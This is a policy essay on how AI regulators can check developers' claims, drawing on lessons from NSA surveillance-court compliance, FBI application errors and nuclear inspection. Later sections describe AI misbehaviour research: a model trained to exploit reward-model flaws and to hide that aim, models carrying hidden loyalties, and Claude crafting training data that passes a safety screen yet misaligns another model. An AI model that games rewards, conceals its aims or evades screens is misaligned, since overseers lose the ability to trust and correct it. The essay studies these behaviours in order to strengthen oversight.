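The National Security Agency attached a glossary to its 2009 review and renamed the alert list the "Activity Detection List", a name it thought more descriptive. The released version of the glossary defines "seed", "selector" and "metadata" but has no entry for "archived data", the phrase that the agency and Judge Walton had understood differently.

AI developers and regulators should start by defining the words that matter most to their agreements. "Deployment" could mean only releasing a model to the public, or it could include letting the company's own staff use it for real work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. "Training data" could mean only the text a model first learns from, or also practice environments and transcripts from older models.

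Writing the definitions might take only a few meetings. To check whether they interpret the definitions the same way, an engineer and an official could separately classify the same 20 examples and compare answers. If the engineer thinks an internal coding assistant is not "deployed" and the official thinks it is, they have found the disagreement before it causes a false report.

A company could still use a glossary to make a strained interpretation official by proposing a narrow definition and hoping the regulator does not notice what it leaves out. People also tend to define only the words that have already caused trouble. Two years after the NSA wrote its glossary for the phone records, the phrase "Internet communications" probably added to the confusion over upstream collection.

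Descriptions also need to make sense on their own. Rule 12 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) requires the government to set out new targeting and minimization procedures "in a clear and self-contained manner". The government may not refer the judge to other documents for the details, unless it is reusing procedures the court has already approved. Boeing's scattered description of MCAS would not have met this requirement.

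### Naming the person, the evidence and the confidence

When Anthropic wrote that its training gave models no direct incentive to make their reasoning look a certain way, readers could not tell who had checked this or how. A regulator could require developers to state who is responsible for each important claim, what evidence supports it and how sure that person is.

Someone has to examine the system to write a statement like this. For example, the head of the team that writes reward code might state that her staff read what the code received in 100 random training episodes and found no reasoning text, so the code probably receives it in fewer than 3 percent of episodes. She would also state that nobody had checked the transcripts inherited from older models.

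Sometime before March 2013, the NSA adopted procedures for checking its statements to the court. The procedures "require all factual statements within the declarations to be verified", according to an inspector general's report quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Failed to Fully Inform FISC Even After It Started Fact-Checking Itself* (2016). But in July 2015 the agency told the court that it had not been deleting some Section 702 records on its list of data to purge. Judge Thomas Hogan was "very surprised", because the court had ruled against a similar practice in another case about four years earlier. As emptywheel points out, the agency should have fact-checked its 2013 and 2014 applications under these procedures, yet neither application disclosed the problem.

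One likely reason is that fact-checkers verify what a statement says, and nobody had written anything about these records. A second check should therefore start from the map of components. For each commitment, the checker would ask which systems could break it and whether the statement covers them all. Disclosing by default in doubtful cases also helps. In 2020 the Department of Justice promised to put in writing its lawyers' practice of "erring in favor of disclosing" information relevant to whether the court should approve surveillance.

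Naming the evidence does not guarantee that it is sound. The FBI must keep a file of documents supporting the facts in its applications to watch individuals. In the Department of Justice's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020), the government argued that its policies and procedures gave the court grounds to rely on the bureau's accuracy. Less than three months later, the department's inspector general reported that he had been unable to review the original files for 4 of 29 applications and had found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in all of the other 25.

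People who have to sign a statement may also word it vaguely to protect themselves. Anthropic made its sentence about incentives easier to defend by adding the word "generally", but readers learned far more from the share of affected episodes.

### Correcting errors and announcing changes

Some errors will get through. When the government reports a misstatement to the surveillance court under Rule 13, it must make any necessary correction, explain the circumstances, describe any changes to how it will use its authority, and propose what to do with information it obtained because of the mistake. A report of a violation must cover much the same points.

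An AI regulator could adopt most of this unchanged. A developer would have to say what it will do with models it trained or released because of the error, rather than with information obtained by mistake. It should also list every other document that repeated the false statement. In making such a list, Anthropic might have noticed that its February 2026 documents were inconsistent about the smaller leak of reasoning text.

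According to the inspector general's 2013 table, NSA lawyers decided whether an incident met the criteria for reporting to the Justice Department, which then decided whether Rule 13 required it to tell the court. The judges therefore heard only about incidents that two sets of government lawyers had decided to report. An AI developer could keep a log of the corrections it considered too minor to report, so that someone could review those decisions later.

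Notice of new methods can come too late. Rule 11 requires the government to explain any new surveillance technique in a memorandum before asking to use it, and to address new issues when it uses an old technique in a new setting. The rule was in force in April 2011, but the government filed a Section 702 application the day before the NSA told Justice Department lawyers about the bundled messages.

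The phone records program had stricter rules by then. From 2009 the NSA needed approval from both the Justice Department and the court before introducing a new automated search. It also promised to translate court orders into technical requirements before changing the system's design. A single team would oversee the whole system, partly to prevent "an isolated decision to connect a tool or process" to the database.

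AI engineers change a training pipeline so often that a regulator could not read a notice about every change. The developer could instead use its map to identify the components each commitment depends on. Changing one of those components would trigger an automatic check, and the developer would notify the regulator only if an answer in the table changed, for instance from "probably" to "unknown". The check would also catch some accidental changes, which a duty to announce planned changes would miss. It would fail if the map was wrong or if engineers added a component without recording it.

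### Testing a repair before relying on it

Judge Walton had good reason in March 2009 to demand a sworn statement that the NSA's repairs had passed their tests. Analysts had made hundreds of improper searches even after the agency changed its search tool. In the separate case of the broken filter, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the NSA had a software patch that might have prevented the failure but had not included it in the newly installed system.

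The agency's later tests were more convincing. Technical staff tested the barrier called Emphatic Access Restriction by trying searches with approved and unapproved numbers, and only the approved searches worked. They spent only two days on the first tests because the repair was urgent, then ran the full set again the following week. Compliance staff also audited three months of system logs.

The barrier also blocked searches by the technicians who checked incoming records. They had been allowed to search with unapproved numbers to make sure the software read each format correctly. The NSA warned that blocking these searches could result in badly formatted data, and its engineers had to build an exception for the technicians.

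An AI developer that has cut off its reward code's access to reasoning text could test the repair by planting a unique phrase in the reasoning and searching for it in everything the code receives. Engineers should run the test on the faulty version first, because a test that misses the known fault can't show whether the repair worked. They should then run it on the actual training system and repeat it for every new training environment. The work might delay training by a few days.

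It is harder to prove that a repair to learned behavior has worked. For example, Opus 4.5's remarks about being tested dropped early on, but the drop disappeared as training continued. A developer therefore has to test the version it will use. Walton's other warning, that a repair for one problem will not necessarily prevent the next, also applies.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

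A safety case can combine the other remedies. The map supplies the facts, named people vouch for them, and tests support the claims about repairs. Some of OpenAI's claims are specific enough to test. For example, the company says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which staff could check by timing a halt.

But a well-organized argument can rest on a false premise. In 2006 the NSA could have written a safety case for the alert list, arguing that the court allowed searches with approved numbers, that every number on the list was approved, and that the process was therefore lawful. The conclusion would have followed from the premises, but the second premise was false. Anthropic's February report on sabotage was a similar kind of argument, and it also included a reassuring claim about training that the company later had to correct. A safety case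 should therefore state when and how each premise was last checked, and reviewers should spend more time on the premises than on the reasoning.

### Penalties that do not discourage corrections

California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent.

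Heavy fines make lying more expensive, but they can also discourage a company from admitting an honest mistake. Suppose a developer discovers that it gave a regulator false information and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone else will find out. If the fine for concealment is $1 million, keeping quiet costs $100,000 on average. A company that considers only money will report the error only if doing so costs less than $100,000. Multiplying all the fines by ten would not change its choice. The regulator therefore has to make the penalty for a prompt correction much smaller than the penalty for concealment.

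A company might also avoid looking for mistakes. SB 53 partly deals with this by exempting a developer's statements only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If regulators and courts decide that a reasonable company maps its pipeline and checks its statements, a developer that never looked will find it hard to claim the exemption. But the exemption will give developers a reason not to look if sincere belief is enough to qualify.

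In ODNI's *John DeLong Press Briefing* (2013), the NSA's compliance director said that "no one at NSA thinks a mistake is okay" and that his program aimed to prevent mistakes and correct the rest as early as possible. Penalties should serve both aims. A sensible rule would waive the fine when a company had taken reasonable care, found the error itself and reported it within days. Anyone who knew about an error and stayed silent would pay the full fine. Companies would have to repair the system whether or not they were fined. They would also have to keep dated records of their checks, because they might lie about when they discovered an error.

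The surveillance court relied little on punishment. No public record shows that it held anyone in contempt over the alert list, and the government kept reporting errors, though the NSA also kept making them. Walton's strongest measure was restricting the agency's access to the phone records until it had finished its review and shown that its repairs worked. A similar delay in using or releasing a new model would probably worry a large AI developer more than a million-dollar fine.

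## Remedies that let a regulator check for itself

Even a careful developer can misdescribe its own system, so a regulator also has to verify what it is told. That requires evidence that the developer neither selected nor interpreted. A developer's summary of its test results doesn't qualify, because the developer has done both. The raw records are better, because the regulator can interpret them itself, but the developer may still have chosen which records to send.

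### Technical advisers

An expert adviser helps a reviewer interpret evidence, but someone else usually selects that evidence. The surveillance court has been able to appoint such advisers since the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The current law (govinfo, *Title 50*) lets a judge appoint an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, "to provide technical expertise" in any case. The judge must appoint an amicus if a case presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate.

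The court did not name its first three technologists until October 2018. Six senators had urged Judge Collyer to add one in July 2017, according to emptywheel's *If a Tech Amicus Falls in the Woods but Rosemary Collyer Ignores* (2017). Emptywheel doubted that this would help, because Collyer had just reviewed the NSA's upstream violations without consulting even a legal amicus. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) points out that she also failed to issue the finding the law requires when a judge declines to appoint an amicus.

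The surveillance court and the court that hears its appeals still rarely appoint amici. Chin (2021) lists 19 appointments from 2015 to 2020. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2022) reported seven for 2021, and its later reports add four for 2022, none for 2023 and seven for 2024. That makes 37 in ten years, during which the surveillance court received about 8,800 applications. The low rate means little by itself, because most applications concern a single target and raise no technical question. But the judges seem to have used only one designated technologist, the former NSA computer scientist Ben Johnson, who accounts for three or four of the 37 appointments.

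Johnson's role is public in only one case, decided in March 2020, which was a dispute over the meaning of the word "facilities" in FISA. The court rejected the narrower meaning the amicus proposed, according to Georgetown Law's *In re [REDACTED] Non-U.S. Persons*.

Amici also depend on others for information. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued that the FBI's minimization procedures differed from a version the court had approved in 2011. She had no access to the 2011 version, so she could not tell whether the wording had changed. Two amici told Chin that access to information was the part of the system most in need of reform. At least once, the court refused to let an amicus consult a colleague from the same panel.

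The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made amici more common but gave them less freedom. The court must now appoint one for every review of Section 702 rules, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The amicus should, as far as practicable, know about privacy and intelligence collection, but the law does not require technical knowledge. It also limits amici to "the specific issues identified by the court". Two amici whom Chin interviewed before the change had felt free to raise other issues. The new limit is a serious weakness, because a judge cannot identify an issue that nobody has mentioned. In May 2006, Judge Howard could not have asked an amicus about the alert list, because the application he approved did not mention it.

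The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, four of them technologists. The two newest members, who joined in February 2026, are both lawyers.

Even lawyers who know surveillance law well need technical help. Patel and Koreh, for example, write that an email from New York to Los Angeles would probably split into several multi-communication transactions on the way. A technologist would have quickly caught this mistake. The email splits into packets, and a transaction is a group of packets.

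Britain gives its technologists more freedom. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how new technology affects surveillance and how agencies can intrude less on people's privacy. It may raise subjects without being asked, and the agencies must give its members the information they need.

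But the panel has not prevented serious misunderstandings. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing data without properly applying the legal safeguards. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014, before the panel existed, until April 2019. Experts who give general advice are unlikely to discover that one agency is failing to delete files from one system, so someone has to inspect the system itself.

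### Watching the system work

On 4 August 2009, Judge Bates of the surveillance court wrote to the Attorney General with concerns about the phone records program. On 1 September, he and two other judges on the court, Walton and Thomas Hogan, attended a demonstration, apparently at the NSA, according to emptywheel's *John Bates Intervened in the Phone Dragnet Problems*. Two days later, Walton allowed the agency to approve its own searches again.

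A demonstration can clarify what documents have left vague. A judge who saw an analyst's two screens, for example, would quickly understand how someone could search the wrong database. But the NSA chose what to show, and it presented the program in the context of a current operation against a possible threat to the United States. The judges therefore saw the program at its most useful, and presumably did not see the email lists that led to the next violation.

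A visitor who controls the inputs learns more. The judges could have brought a list of phone numbers, some approved and some not, picked an analyst to type them in, and asked who would receive the results. Similarly, an AI official could choose a training episode during a visit and ask an engineer to display everything the reward code had received. This would take about an hour, and the company could not rehearse it for every episode, but the official would still have seen only one episode out of perhaps millions.

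### Samples that the reviewer designs

A reviewer needs a sample to learn about the rest. In 2011 the NSA drew the sample of upstream traffic and decided what to count, so it probably gave Judge Bates honest figures for something he would not have chosen to measure.

The number of errors found in the FBI's surveillance applications depended heavily on the counting rule. The Justice Department's inspector general checked 29 applications against the FBI's supporting files. He found an average of about 20 problems in each application whose file he could review, and about 65 in the worst, according to Patel and Koreh. The FBI then reviewed 14 of the 29 and reported "[o]nly sixty-four errors" in total, or fewer than five per application, and considered one of them material.

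Much of the difference came from what each side counted as an error. The inspector general looked for evidence in the file that agents were supposed to compile before going to court, while the FBI also accepted evidence from elsewhere in its records. The FBI's method tests whether the facts were right, but not whether agents had documented them at the time, as the inspector general's does. Both are useful, but a judge who received only the FBI's figure might conclude that the agents had been careful. A regulator should therefore define in writing what counts as an error before the review begins.

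Sampling can also test the people who do the routine checking. Justice Department lawyers must now review every decision to target someone under Section 702, and the inspector general must audit a sample of the decisions they have reviewed, according to the government's summary *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*. If the lawyers have been approving targets too easily, the audit should show it.

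A regulator that samples from a list cannot find items missing from it. The Justice Department must also review every FBI search for information about an American, but it could not review searches that the FBI had made through its filter and never recorded. An AI regulator should avoid relying on an inventory that the company wrote for the regulator to sample. Automatic logs of every job on the company's computing cluster would be safer, because engineers keep them for their own use and would notice large gaps.

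A reviewer can also design a sample to find rare faults. Suppose a company has 500 practice environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01 percent of training episodes, always exposes reasoning text to the reward code. A reviewer sampling episodes at random would again need about 30,000 to be fairly sure of finding the fault, but one who took an episode from each environment would find it with 500.

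The company should not be able to alter records after learning which ones the regulator wants. It could first give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would then choose which files to inspect and check that they still matched their fingerprints. This would take little effort, but it would not expose records that were false from the start.

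### What access to a model is worth

Samples of training records show how a company trained its model, but not necessarily what the model learned. To test whether outsiders could work that out, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it, in an experiment at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, and it began adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim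 of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams had three days to discover a model's aim, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They used interpretability tools, searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed.

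This is encouraging evidence that access helps, but there were only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. The training documents also spelled out the flaws, which gave clues to anyone who searched them. There might be no such clues if a model picked up a bad aim by accident.

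Later work makes the value of access to the weights less certain. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate the models with different tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only conversation with the model and used a wide variety of prompts generated by other models. The agent may have used the interpretability tools badly, since some that worked well on their own did not improve its results. It also found behaviors more easily when the models had learned them from documents rather than from examples of the behavior. The 2025 model had learned about its flaws from documents, so the human teams may have had a relatively easy case.

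Training data can mislead an inspector too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude could practice against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

A regulator should still ask for both the weights and the data. The data can settle factual questions about training even when it does not explain the model, and the weights let an official test the model without the company watching. Officials could do this work on the company's own machines, which would reduce the risk of theft.

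### Inspectors who stay

All these checks happen at particular moments, but developers change their systems every week. Some industries have permanent on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Staffing the six AI companies that have agreed to hire auditors at the Federal Reserve's level would require 90 to 120 people.

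A resident inspector can watch how staff use a model before its release and attend the meetings where someone mentions an odd result. NSA staff saw signs of the alert list problem every day, and an outsider who sat among them and had read the reports to the court might have noticed that the reports contradicted what the staff were seeing.

Resident inspectors can also miss problems for years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had inspectors at the plant while this was happening, but their presence was not enough because the agency relied on the operator's account of the lid, which they had not examined properly themselves. The operator had told the agency in 2001 that its inspections of the lid were adequate, and in 2006 the operator agreed to pay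 $28 million to settle a Justice Department case over false statements.

Another danger is that residents become too familiar with the people and routines they oversee. An amicus told Chin that the surveillance court's permanent legal staff worked through the same forms with the same people, "with no fresh eyes in the process". Rotating the residents would help, and so would occasionally sending a separate team to repeat some of their checks.

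Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to put evaluators inside frontier AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control.

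Whether Sacks is right would depend largely on details such as whether the company can dismiss the evaluators or choose what they see. If it can, they would lend it credibility without checking much. Amodei's proposal would be considerably stronger if the law also stopped companies from withdrawing a subject midway, as Anthropic did with METR.

### Auditors and a FINRA for AI

The auditors promised under the White House accord are due by 31 December. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

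*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with private auditors who measured factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory normally hired its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

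Auditing a training pipeline is much harder than measuring smoke, but Gujarat's arrangement would be easy to copy. Companies could pay into a common fund, and CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, could assign the auditors and send a second team to recheck part of their work. Because there are so few qualified auditors, the same ones would repeatedly audit the same companies, and random assignment would protect their independence less than it did in Gujarat.

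Some AI companies and lawmakers favor a permanent industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them. An AI version might set testing standards, accredit evaluators and withdraw a model's certification. It could pay specialists more than a government agency can and update its tests faster.

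The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a private body that could keep a model off the market would be exercising government power, which the Constitution does not let Congress simply hand over. A federal appeals court has held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. Closer government supervision would answer the objection but bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

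Cato instead proposes several private bodies, each specializing in one risk and answering to an agency that knows the field. The cybersecurity body, for instance, would report to the federal cybersecurity agency. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them, and only government could compel disclosure or block a release. Cato admits that companies might shop around for the most lenient body.

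Splitting the work by risk could also leave the shared pipeline unexamined, a problem that Cato does not discuss. Reward code that reads a model's reasoning weakens the evidence on both cybersecurity and biological risks, but it falls under neither. Each body might assume that another had examined the pipeline, much as the NSA's lawyers and operational staff relied on each other in 2006. CAISI, or one of the bodies, would need explicit responsibility for it.

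Brokerage is also easier to verify than AI training. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so an inspector can compare one firm's records with another's. A training run has no second party, except perhaps a cloud company that rents out the computers and can confirm how long they ran.

### AI as an aid to reviewers

The evidence on how well AI judges research is discouraging for understaffed reviewers who hope it can do some of their work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

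Guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval around the best model's score runs from about 50 to 69 percent, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Newer models have not clearly improved on it. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. A regulator should not let a current model decide whether a company's safety plan is good enough.

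A better use of a model is to search a company's system cards, risk reports and letters to officials and list every pair of statements that seem to conflict. An official could check each pair in a few minutes, so false alarms would do little harm. Missed conflicts are more worrying, because nobody would see them. To estimate how many the model misses, officials could plant 50 contradictions in a set of documents and count how many it finds.

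A regulator might also have to use a model made by the company under review to search and interpret the evidence. Repeating the search with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model on government computers, would be a sensible precaution.

### Which remedy for which kind of ignorance

A regulator with a small budget should start looking for faults in the human-built parts of a system by taking its own samples of raw training records. Sampling is cheap, requires no scientific breakthrough, and could have caught the largest known error in Anthropic's reward code. Resident inspectors and technical advisers improve the samples because they know which systems exist and what the company's terms mean. Auditors can do the same work if someone other than the company chooses them.

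To find out what a model has learned, a regulator needs direct access and repeated experiments, and the results will be less certain. It also needs to know how good its own investigators are. It could have a developer plant hidden behaviors in some test models, mix in a few ordinary models, and see what the investigators find. If they found 12 of 20 planted behaviors, officials would know not to rely heavily on a clean report about a real model. Accidental behaviors may be harder to find than planted ones, so even that score could overstate the investigators' ability.

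These remedies cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as the full history of the older models whose transcripts train new ones. Nor can they show how a model will behave in a situation that neither the company nor the regulator has imagined. In both cases, a regulator can at least insist that the company say plainly what nobody knows, then decide whether to allow the model to be used anyway.
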